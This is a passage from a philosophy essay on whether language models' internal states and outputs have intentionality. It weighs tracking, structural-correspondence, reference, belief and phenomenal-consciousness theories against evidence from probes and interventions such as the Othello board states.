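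This result supports the view that a model trained on tokens can represent something other than tokens. However, a program generated the random games, so nobody placed any discs. The moves and the rules determine what is on E6. The transcripts therefore can't be wrong about the board in the way that texts about Paris can be wrong about Paris.

Shea's account also makes content depend on history, so a version of the swamp person case applies to AI models. If a random number generator happened to produce exactly the weights of the trained Othello model, every probe and intervention would give the same results, but the new model's states would at first represent nothing. Some people will see this as a reason to look for another kind of function. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) argues for an alternative to functions that come from a system's causal history. Such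 an alternative would be useful in practice to a researcher who has a model's weights but not its training records.

### When a matching shape counts

Shea's condition on structure needs a definition of correspondence. Suppose we pair each internal state *a* with a thing *f*(*a*) outside the model. The pairing preserves structure if a relation *R* holds between two states exactly when a relation *S* holds between the things we paired them with:

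*R*(*a*, *b*) if and only if *S*(*f*(*a*), *f*(*b*))

A correspondence like this is easy to find. We can pair any five model states with any five cities and call two states "linked" whenever their cities are within 500 kilometres of each other. The links then match the map perfectly, but we have learned nothing about the model. A correspondence matters only if the system uses the relation between its internal states.

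Williams gives the example of place cells in a rat's hippocampus, each of which is most active when the rat is in a certain location. Cells for neighbouring locations have strong connections and tend to be active together, so the pattern of connections matches the layout of the rat's surroundings. According to several models of route planning, rats use these connections to find the shortest way to a goal. If those models are right, the match explains how the rat gets there.

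Researchers have found many structural matches between language models' internal states and the world, but less evidence that the models use them. Abdou and colleagues (2021) found that text-only models tended to produce similar vectors for the names of similar colours. The match was modest but statistically significant. The directions for latitude and longitude are another structural match.

Williams describes two ways a match like this could mislead. It could be a coincidence, or the model's states could correspond to patterns in language that happen to correspond to the world. Writers may use "turquoise" in much the same contexts as "teal" because the colours look alike. A model that captured only how people use the words would then have a similar structure to the colours, even if the colours played no part in explaining its success.

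*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) gives this possibility more weight. In language models, the vectors for the months of the year lie roughly in a circle, those for historical dates along a curve, and those for places on a curved sheet like a map. The paper traces these shapes to simple statistics about which words appear together. It proves this for word-embedding models, which are simpler than modern language models, and finds that the predictions also hold for larger models. So finding a map of cities inside a model is not evidence that the model learned more than word statistics.

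The map could still be about more than words. Someone could draw a rough map of France from a table of train times and then use it to decide which way to drive. A map's origin doesn't settle what it represents, and on Shea's account we have to find out which correspondence explains its user's success.

Williams, following Shea, divides this into two questions. One is whether later processing is sensitive to the internal relation. For example, neurons might differ slightly in hue, and by chance those differences might match something in a person's surroundings. The match would represent nothing, because nothing in the brain responds to a neuron's hue.

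There is some evidence that language models are sensitive to relations between vectors. Merullo and colleagues (2024) studied how models answer a question about the capital of Poland after seeing that the capital of France is Paris. At certain layers, the model added a particular vector to its state, and without it the model would have answered "Poland" instead of "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same vector as the model was about to name other countries, "China" became "Beijing" and "Somalia" became "Mogadishu". In many other cases the right capital only moved up the model's ranking, and in 37 per cent the change had no effect. Williams suggests that the model might be working out the step from France to Paris and taking the same step from Poland, though he admits that this goes beyond the results.

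The other question is whether the system's success depends on how well the internal relation matches a particular structure outside the system. The distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might match the distances between asteroids in a distant galaxy. Even if the frog's brain were sensitive to those distances, the asteroids wouldn't help explain how it catches flies. The vector that turns "China" into "Beijing" could likewise match both the relation between countries and their capitals and a pattern in how people use the names. To find out which one explains the model's success, we have to know what counts as success for the model.

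### Which conditions models meet

Goldstein and Levinstein collect five conditions that philosophers have placed on mental representation and argue that language models meet all of them.

| Condition | Evidence they cite |
|---|---|
| Internal states carry information about the world | Probes that read the Othello board from the model's states |
| The states affect what the system does | Interventions on the board state, and studies that trace the steps between input and output in Claude 3.5 Haiku |
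| They do so in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning | A model that learned a general method of addition, and GPT-4's judgements about what counts as a mop |
| Their structure mirrors what they represent | Experiments on colours, directions, places and dates |
| They result from selection | Training that keeps whatever weights reduce the model's errors |

An experiment by Patel and Pavlick (2022) is among the best evidence about structure. They gave GPT-3, which had learned only from text, grids of 0s containing a single 1 and asked in which direction the 1 lay. After seeing examples only for directions such as north and east, GPT-3 could also answer correctly for south and west. It succeeded even when the researchers rotated the grids so that the words no longer had their usual meanings. This is stronger evidence than a structural match alone, because GPT-3 apparently needed the relations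 between the directions to answer correctly. But the experiment tested only GPT-3's answers and didn't show which internal states produced them.

Goldstein and Levinstein also report results that count against their view. Some models that have learned "A is B" fail to answer questions about B. Even the Othello model may choose its moves by applying thousands of narrow rules to the board rather than a few general ones. Goldstein and Levinstein add that some of the conditions come in degrees and that a robot vacuum cleaner might partly meet some of them.

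The conclusion is weakened because the evidence comes from different systems. The Othello model provides most of the evidence for information and causal effects, while GPT-3 and other models provide the evidence for structure. Even if every row of the table is correct, it doesn't show that any single state meets all five conditions. Different conditions might also assign different contents to the same state. Its structure could match the positions of cities, for example, while training selected it for predicting words. Shea's account avoids this problem by requiring the same correspondence to explain the system's success.

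### Predicting text or getting the world right

Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but hardly anyone has heard the news. People go on writing that the capital is Warsaw, and so does a model that nobody has retrained. The model's answer is now wrong if its task is to name the capital, but as good as it was before if its task is to predict what people will write.

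Williams decides between these tasks by looking at what stabilised the model's behaviour. In pre-training, the algorithm rewards the model for predicting the next words of a text even if they are false, so a model with only this training has the task of producing probable text. Fine-tuning can reward answers for being true and penalise them for being false, so a model trained this way can have the task of getting things right. Williams agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière here, and so faces the same objection about judges who share a false belief.

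A model whose task is to predict text might still represent the world in order to do it. To continue a story about a student who is bad at geography, for example, a model could start from the true capitals and work out which mistakes the student would make, or it could rely only on word patterns. Williams proposes an experiment to tell these possibilities apart. Writers probably mention Australia more often with Sydney than with its capital, Canberra, and Nigeria more often with Lagos than with Abuja. A researcher could adjust the model's states to match either the true capitals or the word patterns more closely, and see which change improves its performance more. Better performance would mean better text prediction for a model with only pre-training, and more true answers for one whose fine-tuning rewarded accuracy.

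Chen and colleagues (2023) have done part of this. They used a probe to find directions for latitude and longitude in two models, then pushed the models' states for cities away from the correct positions. The models became much worse at naming the country each city was in. Pushing the states towards the correct positions helped only slightly. Williams finds this suggestive but incomplete. Both models had only been pre-trained, so by his standard the researchers should have measured the probability of the answers rather than their truth. They also didn't compare the effect with that of disturbing the states' match to word patterns.

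The choice of task makes little difference to the Othello model. Every game in its training data was legal, so predicting the next move well almost always coincides with getting the board right. But if many of the transcripts contained the same illegal move, made by players who had misread the board, a good predictor would sometimes predict that move even though the real board didn't allow it.

Predicting text about Paris and giving true answers about it require different outputs whenever people write something false about the city. If the model's task is to predict text, the Paris activity is about the city only if the model makes its predictions by tracking facts about the city, and nobody has yet compared this with the alternative in the way Williams proposes. If the task is to give true answers, the case that the activity is about the city is stronger, provided that fine-tuning shaped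 or maintained the activity for that purpose. To apply these theories, a researcher therefore has to know what the raters rewarded and whether they checked the facts, and she can't learn either from the finished model.

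## Judging model states by truth, reference and belief

Some definitions require more than a correspondence that helps a system succeed. They count a state as intentional only if it can be true or false, refers to something, or functions as a belief. Philosophers have mostly argued about whether the sentences a model produces meet these conditions, and their claims about outputs don't always apply to internal states.

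Suppose Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. She has never heard of Peano before and learns nothing else about him. She repeats the claim to her maths teacher. Her claim is false, because Kurt Gödel proved the result, but she has still referred to the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano, even though her only belief about him is wrong. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, adapt this case from Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, who think a language model can refer to Peano in much the same way.

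### A chain of uses

According to a view that Saul Kripke made influential, someone gave Peano his name, other people picked it up from them, and Lucy's use is a late link in that chain. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model's use can be another link. Critics object that a model receives only strings of letters, which don't determine whom a name refers to. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the strings in its training text have "particular histories of meaningful use", and that these histories do determine whom the name refers to. The reply relies on a principle that Hattiangadi and Schoubye call weak deference, according to which a use of a word has its conventional meaning if the user acquired the word by interacting with a community that has used it with that meaning.

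Kripke also required that someone who picks up a name intend to use it for whatever the people she got it from used it for. If Lucy likes the name and gives it to her pet aardvark, she still has the word from the same website, but now she uses it to refer to the aardvark. On his account, this is because she lacks that intention.

A model may not intend anything. Steffen Koch, quoted in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, answers that the model's design keeps the referent the same, as an intention does for Lucy, because developers build models to go on using words as the training texts use them. Mandelkern and Linzen suggest that even in people the intention must be minimal, perhaps only a general intention to be part of a linguistic community. They know of no clear argument that models lack it.

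*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* objects that Koch misdescribes the training. It compares training to counting how often philosophers write "and", a count that doesn't depend on what they meant. The comparison seems inadequate, because someone who counts words doesn't go on to use them, whereas a model prints "Peano" near "axioms" and "Turin" because people used the name for a man who published axioms and taught in Turin. The objection also relies partly on ChatGPT's answers about how it works, which at best repeat what people have published.

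### The argument that outputs mean nothing

Hattiangadi and Schoubye have two premises:

1. A model's outputs have literal meanings only if the model has certain intentions.
2. Models don't have those intentions.
3. So their outputs have no literal meanings.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with an example involving an ambiguous word. Sita sees something in a window, takes it for the flying kind of bat, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so they naturally take her to mean that kind. She has still said something false, which suggests that her intention, not the most natural interpretation, determines what "bat" means here. They then argue more generally that any string of letters could belong to infinitely many possible languages, so something about the speaker has to determine which one she is using.

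The most serious challenge to this premise is that the intentions might belong to other people. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* describes a father and son, both called Samuel, who share an email account. Each gets automatic messages from the bank addressed to "Samuel". Each message refers to just one of them, though nobody at the bank has either in mind. The father's intention when he filled in a form, together with the general purposes of the bank and its programmers, seem to be enough to determine which Samuel a message refers to. Similarly, the people who establish a convention for using "Peano" may need intentions even if not everyone who follows it does.

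Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that nobody has filled in a form to settle what "bat" means in a model's output. But that would make some outputs indeterminate without making all of them meaningless. Their general argument about possible languages is meant to cover the rest, but a defender of the model can reply by pointing to its training. A model trained on English continues English texts, which distinguishes English from the countless languages that could have used the same strings.

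Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the second premise by pointing out that a program may split "Peano" into pieces that mean nothing alone. The model assigns "bat" the same vector in either sense. The same kind of network can process proteins or brain scans, so it cannot register that its vectors encode language. When Sita tells someone how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she recalls facts about subway trains, but they say a model has stored only facts about which tokens go together.

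This describes the network's input better than what later layers do with it. The first vector for "bat" is the same in both senses, but attention soon produces a different vector for each, as it does for the two senses of "Paris". Hattiangadi and Schoubye also set a low standard for intentions. They don't want to imply that children consciously think about conventions, so they allow implicit intentions, which a speaker has if a thought with the right content explains what she says. Swapping the activity along Claude's "spider" direction for "ant" changed the model's answer about legs, so if that activity was about spiders, it came close to meeting this standard.

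Hattiangadi and Schoubye can reply that the activity was only about how people use the word "spider", not about spiders. They may be right, but to show it they would need a theory of what internal states are about. Their second premise therefore assumes an answer to whether a model's internal states have content, so it can't settle that question.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain why a model's outputs seem meaningful. In an example they adapt from Putnam, an ant crawling across sand happens to trace an English sentence. A reader can't help understanding it, though she knows the ant has said nothing. In effect, she pretends that a speaker wrote it. They call the result ersatz meaning, and they think people can still learn a lot by giving a model's outputs ersatz meanings.

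### A library, and a name nobody had used

A photocopy of a biography of Peano is about Peano, even if the page blew into a faulty photocopier and was copied by accident. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, call this kind of meaning derivative. They ask whether models could be like libraries, which pass on what people wrote without having beliefs, desires or intentions of their own.

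An obvious difficulty is that models print sentences nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald begin their answer with a simple program that copies single words at random from a large collection of texts. When it prints "Peano", the word refers to Peano. If it happens to print "Peano was Italian", the sentence as a whole means nothing, because only luck put the words together. A second program takes a sentence someone wrote and swaps the name for another. It might turn "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Peano was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the structure of the original. Lederman and Mahowald think modern models reliably preserve what they call intelligibility. A string is intelligible if somebody could understand it by the conventions of the language. Models trained on intelligible text print more of it, and would print gibberish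 if they were trained on gibberish.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye object by imagining a community whose language has the same sentences as English but very different meanings. A model trained on its texts would have the same weights and outputs as one trained on English, so they conclude that outputs aren't sensitive to intelligibility. But the imaginary texts are still intelligible to the people who wrote them. A photocopier would also produce identical pages in both communities, and the copies would still mean whatever the originals meant.

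New names are harder to reconcile with the library comparison. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a real historical figure, make up a new name for them and give some facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who had criticised the French monarchy in a pamphlet, joined the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. Lederman and Mahowald think the name refers to Robespierre. If so, it can't have inherited its referent from the training text, where nobody uses it for him. They also suggest asking a model to draw a picture with keyboard characters, name its parts and describe it. The named parts wouldn't exist until the model drew them.

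Could the new name get its referent from people in some other way? Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates:

| People whose attitudes might help | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Raters who judged the model's answers in training | A model without this training could probably do the task too |
| The model's creators | One team might build a model as a chatbot and another might build the same model only to measure how probable sentences are |
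| The person who wrote the prompt | A random process could have produced the same prompt |
| The reader | If a frog's croak before rain sounded like "rain", a listener could learn about the weather from it, but the croak still wouldn't be a word |

They say the simplest explanation would be that the model intended to refer to Robespierre. They take new names as some evidence that models have intentions, at least under interpretationism. On this view, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well.

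The evidence is modest, because the new name can be explained using only old words. The passage describes a person in ordinary English, and "Marion Starlight" could stand for whoever fits the description, as "Santa Claus" may stand for someone who brings presents at Christmas. The parts of a picture are even easier to describe. The proposal works less well for Robespierre, since much of the description also fits Saint-Just, who sat on the same committee and died on the same day. Someone who likes the library comparison could accept that the name doesn't quite pick out one man. She could also hold that most of a model's text is meaningful but that its new names don't refer, a position Lederman and Mahowald view with some sympathy.

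### Using a name without a mind

A model seems to do more with names than a library, which only stores them. Some theories in the philosophy of language about what it takes to use a name can apply to models without assuming that they have minds.

Gareth Evans held that a community maintains a naming practice for each name, a body of information that people associate with its bearer. Producers can recognise the bearer and add to this information from their own dealings with him, while consumers only take information from the practice. Peano's colleagues in Turin were producers, and everyone who uses his name today is a consumer. A model could be a consumer too, because its training has given it much of the information people associate with "Peano", and it can rephrase that information and use it in new answers. It would depend entirely on human producers, as Lucy does when she talks about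 Peano.

Evans thought that a speaker must intend to take part in a particular naming practice. To count models as consumers, we have to drop that condition and find another way to decide which practice a speaker is taking part in when two people share a name. Later events might help. For example, if the output goes on to discuss axioms, "Peano" referred to the mathematician and not to a customer of the same name. This seems plausible for long passages, but a single sentence may contain nothing that determines who the name refers to.

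Ruth Millikan's theory relies even less on the speaker's mind. A word survives because it does something useful for speakers and hearers, and this history gives it its function. "Peano" has survived because it helps people exchange information about Peano. An ant that traced the name in the sand would not be reproducing it because of that history. A model arguably does reproduce it for that reason, since its training makes it sensitive to when and why people have used the name. But a program that merely prints the word most likely to follow the previous one also depends on that history, though much less subtly, so it is hard to see exactly where meaningful use should begin.

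*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* instead explains the truth of a model's sentences by what its designers built it to do. A thermostat intends nothing, but when it displays "The temperature is 70.3 F" it displays a truth, because its designers built it to display truths about the temperature. Designers likewise built ChatGPT to produce true and relevant sentences. A duplicate that came into existence by accident would print the same sentences, but they would be neither true nor false.

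The two teams in the table are a problem for this view. If both teams' models answered a question about Peano in the same words, it would be odd for only the chatbot's answer to mean anything. A defender could accept that result, since a mark that looks like the number 70 isn't a temperature reading unless someone built the device to take temperatures. But she would then have to say that the measuring team's model printed nothing about Peano, even though it had learned about him from the same texts as the chatbot.

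### Whether borrowed meaning passes inward

Even Lucy's printed words have derived intentionality, because they depend on her thoughts and other people's. The views on which a model's outputs are meaningful differ about where that meaning comes from, and only some of them attribute to the model any intentionality of its own.

| Source of the meaning | What the model gets |
|---|---|
| Earlier human uses of the name | Derived intentionality, in its outputs |
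| The texts it learned from, as with a library | Derived intentionality, in its outputs |
| A naming practice that people maintain | Derived intentionality, in its outputs |
| Its designers' intentions | Derived intentionality, in its outputs |
| A reader's pretence | None |
| The model's own beliefs and intentions | Original intentionality in those states, and derived intentionality in its outputs |

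Millikan's theory doesn't fit neatly into the table. She explains the meaning of words by their functions instead of by the speaker's thoughts, so on her view a word's meaning doesn't simply come from a mind. But a model's use of "Peano" would still depend on how people have used the name.

Suppose a researcher finds activity in a model that rises when the model processes either "Peano" or "the Italian who published axioms for arithmetic". People have long used the name "Peano" to communicate, but nobody has used this activity that way, so it isn't part of a chain of uses and doesn't get a meaning from the conventions of English.

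The vectors that the model first assigns to the pieces of the name are a better candidate for borrowed meaning. A computer stores a biography of Peano as a pattern of electrical charges, and the stored text is presumably as much about Peano as the printed one, because a fixed code converts one into the other. A fixed code also links the first vectors to tokens. After several layers have mixed in information from the surrounding text, the activity is no longer a copy of the name in any ordinary sense.

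The designers' intentions don't help much either. Engineers may choose a particular voltage to stand for the temperature in a thermostat, but nobody chose this activity to stand for Peano, and nobody knew about it until the researcher looked. One could say the designers had a general intention for the states produced by training to track whatever they needed to, but that would give the activity at most derived intentionality.

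Lucy can think about Peano only because other people used his name, so a chain of uses seems to determine whom her thought is about as well as whom her word refers to. The same chain might connect the model's activity with Peano. But as Hattiangadi and Schoubye say, not every effect of a cause represents that cause. The wear on Peano's desk, for example, is an effect of his life that isn't about him. The chain can help to determine which man a state represents, but something else has to make the state a representation.

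A tracking account is one way to supply that. Goldstein and Levinstein rely on such accounts to propose that a model's activations refer to things and have truth conditions. If they are right, the activations have original intentionality. Goldstein and Levinstein treat whether the model's outputs are meaningful as a separate question. Someone who speaks no French could read French sentences aloud from a phonetic script, and he would have beliefs whether or not his sentences meant anything. Similarly, a model could have contentful states and meaningless outputs, or the reverse.

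The Peano activity, like the Paris activity, at most refers to something, which isn't enough for a definition that requires a truth condition. A researcher would have to find a state that represents Peano as having done something. She could give a model Lucy's web page, ask who proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and look for a state that links the theorem with Peano. If replacing Peano with Gödel in that state changed the model's other answers about the proof to match, she would have a good candidate. To call the original state false, she would still need a theory on which it is about Peano and the theorem rather than about how the web page uses the two words.

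### Whether a model believes anything

A state can have a truth condition without being a belief. Lucy might merely imagine that Peano proved the theorem, and her imagining would be false too. Goldstein and Levinstein therefore ask separately whether models represent the world, which they answer with some confidence, and whether models have beliefs and desires, which they leave open.

They draw on Robert Stalnaker's definitions of desire and belief, which show why representing something isn't enough. In outline:

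Someone desires *p* if she tends to do what would make *p* true, supposing that her beliefs are correct.

Someone believes *p* if she tends to do what would get her what she desires, supposing that *p* and her other beliefs are correct.

Belief and desire are each defined in terms of the other, so a system can't have beliefs without desires. For example, Lucy tells her teacher that Peano proved the theorem because she believes it and wants to impress him. A model that prints the same sentence may not want anything, and if it doesn't, it has no beliefs by these definitions.

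Interpretationists look for behaviour that beliefs and desires would explain well. Lederman and Mahowald imagine telling a model that Lu is a professor of French history and asking what Lu is like. Its reply describes Lu as someone who does research, holds office hours and reads French. One could in principle predict this reply from the weights, but it is far easier to predict by assuming that the model believes Lu is a history professor. Beliefs would be a much worse explanation of a program that looks up its replies in a list, because the list also predicts the program's mistakes.

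Goldstein and Levinstein find suggestive evidence in games. In the ultimatum game, the first player proposes how to divide some money, and if the second refuses, neither gets anything. Mei and colleagues found that GPT-4 asked for a smaller share as the second player if it had already played as the first. Coding agents provide richer evidence. They break a large task into steps, write code, run tests, and try something else when a plan fails.

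Three things weaken this evidence. An agent's goals come from the user's prompt, it often starts each session with no memory of earlier ones, and its behaviour may reflect a mix of tendencies from different stages of training instead of a single set of desires. The first two seem fairly weak objections on their own, because employees also pursue goals that other people set for them, and a developer can have an agent keep notes between sessions.

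Goldstein and Levinstein worry most about instability, because a small change in the wording of a prompt can change what a model does. If a user asks who proved a theorem, and the model answers Peano to one wording and Gödel to another, it is hard to say which answer it believes. One response is that each conversation produces a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. Another is that the model has a stable desire to please the user and doesn't always say what it believes. The second response needs independent evidence of what the model believes, because otherwise it could explain any inconsistency. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that the evidence on whether models have stable dispositions to act is inconclusive, and they want researchers to test how consistent models' strategies in games remain when the prompt changes.

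Representationalists such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske hold that believing something requires an internal state that represents it and plays the right causal role. Goldstein and Levinstein think this will be easier to check, because researchers can examine a model's states directly. They also consider a stricter requirement, that a model mark some of its representations as true and that this mark help determine its output. The directions that separate true statements from false ones might be such a mark, but the evidence for them is disputed.

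Grace Helton has argued that a person believes something only if she can change her mind when the evidence is strongly against it. A model's weights don't change after training, but if a user shows it Gödel's proof, its internal states change, and its later answers in that conversation may change as well. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a model might therefore have passing beliefs in its activations even if nothing in its weights qualifies as a lasting one.

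On any of these accounts, the Peano activity could at most be part of a belief, much as Lucy's concept of Peano is part of her belief that he proved the theorem. If intentionality requires playing a part in beliefs and desires, the researcher can classify the activity only by finding out whether the model uses it in states that guide its behaviour consistently, and whether that behaviour serves any goals.

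## Judging model states by likeness to the human examples

If we define intentionality by pointing to human thoughts and experiences, the Paris activity has it only if it shares the underlying nature of those examples. Finding out what the activity refers to or what behaviour it guides isn't enough to settle this. Mendelovici thinks the underlying nature is consciousness, while Neander and Shea look for it in the functions of states. The same activity can therefore count as intentional on one theory and not on another.

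### The mismatch problem

Stratman imagines a woman called Lina looking at a tomato. Her visual system tracks, roughly, a disposition to reflect mainly light with wavelengths around 650 nanometres (R650), but she notices a simple, vivid, warm red. Mendelovici uses this case against tracking theories, and Mendelovici and Bourget call it the mismatch problem.

Their argument relies on Leibniz's law, which says that if two things are identical, whatever is true of one is true of the other:

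if redness = R650, then for every property *F*, *F*(redness) if and only if *F*(R650)

R650 is a disposition and has to do with wavelengths. The redness Lina notices doesn't seem to be a disposition or to have anything to do with wavelengths, and R650 doesn't seem vivid or warm. If these appearances are right, redness and R650 are different properties.

The tracking theorist replies that people represent R650 without recognising it, just as they can think about water without recognising it as H2O. Mendelovici and Bourget answer that this could explain why nobody can work out facts about wavelengths by looking at a tomato, but not why R650 would have features that redness lacks. The theorist could say that redness only seems to lack them, but Mendelovici and Bourget see no reason to believe this except a wish to save the theory.

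Their reply relies heavily on introspection. Lina doesn't notice that redness involves wavelengths, but that isn't the same as noticing that it doesn't. Someone looking at a cloud doesn't notice that it consists of droplets, and this is no evidence that it doesn't. Mendelovici already accepts that introspection doesn't reveal what a mental state really is, so she needs a reason to think that it reveals whether a colour is a disposition.

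In *Kolors Without Colors, Representation Without Intentionality*, Mendelovici and Bourget (2020) attribute to Adam Pautz another version of the problem, which relies less on what Lina fails to notice. A certain violet looks more like a certain red than either looks like a certain yellow. But the surface properties behind the violet and the red are each more like the one behind the yellow than they are like each other. Ignorance of wavelengths wouldn't explain why the colours' apparent order of similarity differs from that of the properties vision tracks.

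A tracking theorist could say that the similarity belongs to the vehicles. On one model of colour vision, seeing violet and seeing red both activate a "red channel" in the visual system, but seeing yellow doesn't. So Lina may be noticing a similarity between two of her own states and mistaking it for a similarity between two surfaces. This is again Papineau's dispute with Mendelovici about whether people notice the contents of their experiences or only the vehicles.

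Mendelovici thinks probably nothing has the simple redness that Lina sees. Colour vision would then always be wrong, but it could still help Lina find ripe tomatoes, because it is wrong in the same way every time. A clock that is always ten minutes fast is useful for the same reason.

### Whether relations among thoughts could do better

A philosopher could explain content by functional role instead of tracking. A state's functional role is the way it interacts with other states. For example, the thought that Paris is on the Seine leads to the thought that Paris is on a river. If functional role were enough for content, researchers could in principle find out what a model's states are about by mapping how they affect one another. Mendelovici and Bourget argue that it isn't enough, because the same pattern of inferences always fits more than one interpretation.

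Let *I* be the ordinary interpretation of a set of thoughts, and let π exchange Paris and Rome while leaving everything else where it is. We can then construct another interpretation, *J*:

*J*(name) = π(*I*(name))

*J*(predicate) = the set of π(*x*) for every *x* in *I*(predicate)

Under *J*, "Paris" refers to Rome, and "is on the Seine" applies to Rome instead of Paris. "Paris is on the Seine" is therefore still true, and "Rome is on the Seine" is still false. Every other sentence also keeps its truth value, so whatever followed from a sentence before still follows from it. We can't tell from the inferences whether the thinker has Paris or Rome in mind.

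A defender might say that *J* gives "is on the Seine" a bizarre meaning and that we should prefer natural meanings, but then something besides functional role would help determine content. She could instead add tracking, so that Paris itself helps determine what "Paris" refers to. Mendelovici and Bourget answer that this brings back the mismatch problem.

That answer works well for colours but less well for cities. Nothing people notice in a thought about Paris conflicts with the thought's tracking a city, whereas the vivid red they notice in seeing a colour seems to conflict with the experience's tracking wavelengths. So a philosopher could accept the mismatch argument about colour and still explain thoughts about cities by tracking. The drawback is that the examples would then have two different natures, just as the stones called jade are two different minerals.

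### Consciousness as the source of aboutness

Mendelovici's own theory is a form of the phenomenal intentionality theory, which holds that all actual original intentionality arises from conscious experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) distinguishes three theses of different strengths. All three refer to phenomenal intentional states, which are intentional states that consist in conscious experience. The last column applies the theses to the Paris activity, assuming that the model isn't conscious.

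| Thesis | What it claims | Could the activity be about Paris? |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | All intentional states are phenomenal intentional states | No |
| Moderate | All intentional states either are phenomenal intentional states or depend at least partly on them | Yes, if it depends on conscious states in the right way |
| Weak | Some intentional states are phenomenal intentional states | Yes, even if its aboutness has nothing to do with consciousness |

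The "all" in the strong thesis covers only actual states, so the thesis allows that a merely possible creature could have intentionality without consciousness. Language models are actual, so the thesis applies to them. If a model without consciousness had a state about Paris, the thesis would be false.

Mendelovici holds the strong thesis and thinks that intentional states simply are conscious states. One argument for a view like hers is that tracking a thing doesn't seem enough to bring it before anyone's mind. It is hard to see how merely tracking Paris could enable someone to introspect a thought of Paris or reason with it. By contrast, it seems inconceivable that someone could have a reddish experience without representing redness. Papineau would find this conceivable, since he thinks the conscious side of seeing doesn't represent anything by itself.

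Woodward raises a different difficulty in *Primer, proposal, and paradigm*. He looks at the corner of his office, where two white walls meet a white ceiling. The light falls differently on each surface, so he sees many shades of white, yet all three surfaces look the same colour. He suggests that his experience *has* the varying shades and *represents* the uniform white. If he is right, Mendelovici can't equate what an experience represents with what it is like to have it.

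The strong thesis also has a surprising consequence for human thoughts. Mendelovici and Bourget imagine a philosopher who remarks that mental properties "supervene" on physical ones. When a colleague asks what she means, she pauses, then gives a definition that mentions possible worlds. She had only a rough sense of supervenience when she made the remark, and wasn't thinking of possible worlds. On their view, that rough sense was the whole intentional content of her thought, and the definition is only something she was disposed to say she meant.

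A passing thought of Paris is similar. A traveller's experience at that moment isn't rich enough to distinguish Paris from a perfect copy elsewhere. On the strong thesis, the intentional content of her thought is schematic, and she is disposed to explain, if asked, that she means the capital of France. So even if the model's Paris activity shared the nature of her thought, it wouldn't represent the particular city in Mendelovici's sense. If the model printed an explanation of what it means by "Paris", that wouldn't give the activity even the derived content that her thought has, because on Mendelovici's view such content depends on a disposition to have conscious thoughts about what one means.

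### What the other theses allow

Defenders of the moderate thesis disagree about how an unconscious state gets its content from conscious ones. John Searle thinks such a state must be a disposition to have a conscious state, which rules out content in a model that never has conscious states. Others think the unconscious state must have the right functional connections with conscious states. The Paris activity has some connections with the conscious thoughts of the model's readers, but these philosophers usually mean connections within one person.

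Kriegel's version is easier for a model to satisfy. He holds that an unconscious state has a content if an ideal interpreter, who is perfectly rational and knows all the facts about experience and the physical world, would be disposed to ascribe that content to it. She would know the results of every possible probe and intervention on a model, and if she took some activity in it to be about Paris, it would be about Paris. The activity's intentionality would derive from the conscious mind of this interpreter, who needn't exist, so the model itself needn't be conscious.

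Someone who accepts the weak thesis needs another theory to judge whether the Paris activity is intentional. They could hold that seeing a bottle is intentional because it is conscious, while the Paris activity is intentional because of what it tracks. The encyclopedia doesn't count the weak thesis as a version of the phenomenal intentionality theory.

Both the moderate and weak theses are hard to reconcile with a definition based only on conscious examples. If the model's activity gets its content from an interpreter or from tracking, it doesn't have the same nature as seeing a bottle, so it isn't intentional by that definition. To count it as intentional, a defender of either thesis would have to add some unconscious states to the examples or accept that intentionality has more than one nature. The defender's dispute with Mendelovici could then be partly about what "intentionality" means.

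The strong thesis doesn't exclude machines, because it leaves open which things are conscious. As the encyclopedia points out, consciousness might be a kind of tracking or functional role. If so, a model with the right organisation would be conscious, and its states could therefore be about things.

### Tracking-representations

Mendelovici holds that the unconscious states of early vision and a speaker's tacit knowledge of grammar are at best tracking-representations, which track things without being intentional in her sense.

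Mendelovici and Bourget consider this position friendly to cognitive science, because their disagreement with most theorists is about conscious states. They can accept what a vision scientist says about an edge detector's activity. They could also accept every research result about the Othello model and classify its board states as tracking-representations. Further probes of the same kind would change their verdict only if they also gave them a reason to think the model was conscious.

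A state that we call unconscious might also be conscious without its owner being aware of it. Mendelovici and Bourget compare this to being unaware of a neighbour's experiences. They find the suggestion plausible for some states, such as those that let a person with blindsight identify things he says he can't see. But they doubt that it covers all the unconscious states scientists describe, because there are so many kinds. Since a person could have experiences she isn't aware of, a model's failure to report any experience wouldn't prove that it had none.

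### Looking for a functional nature

Neander begins with tasting coffee, recalling a white sandy beach and imagining walking on Mars, which are much like Mendelovici's examples. She assumes that the aboutness of these states is at base the same phenomenon as representation in cognitive science, and concedes that this is partly a stipulation. She then explains perceptual content in terms of functions. In the simplest case, a state represents *C* if the system that produces it has the function of doing so in response to *C*.

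A toad's visual system responds to both a pattern of light on its retina and the prey that causes the pattern. Neander's rule is that the resulting state is about the most distant cause to which the system has the function of responding, which here is the prey. If training gave the Paris activity the function of responding both to certain words and to the city that people use them to describe, the activity would be about the city under her rule. But people dispute whether the activity has any function beyond responding to words, and if it doesn't, the rule can't make it about the city. Neander also limits her theory to sensory and perceptual states, and it is doubtful that a model processing text has any.

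Shea's conditions apply more easily to models. They require a correspondence to explain success at a task. The Othello model's board states are good candidates for meeting them, and we can judge this without deciding whether the model is conscious. If Shea has identified what makes the human examples about something, then the board states are about something too.

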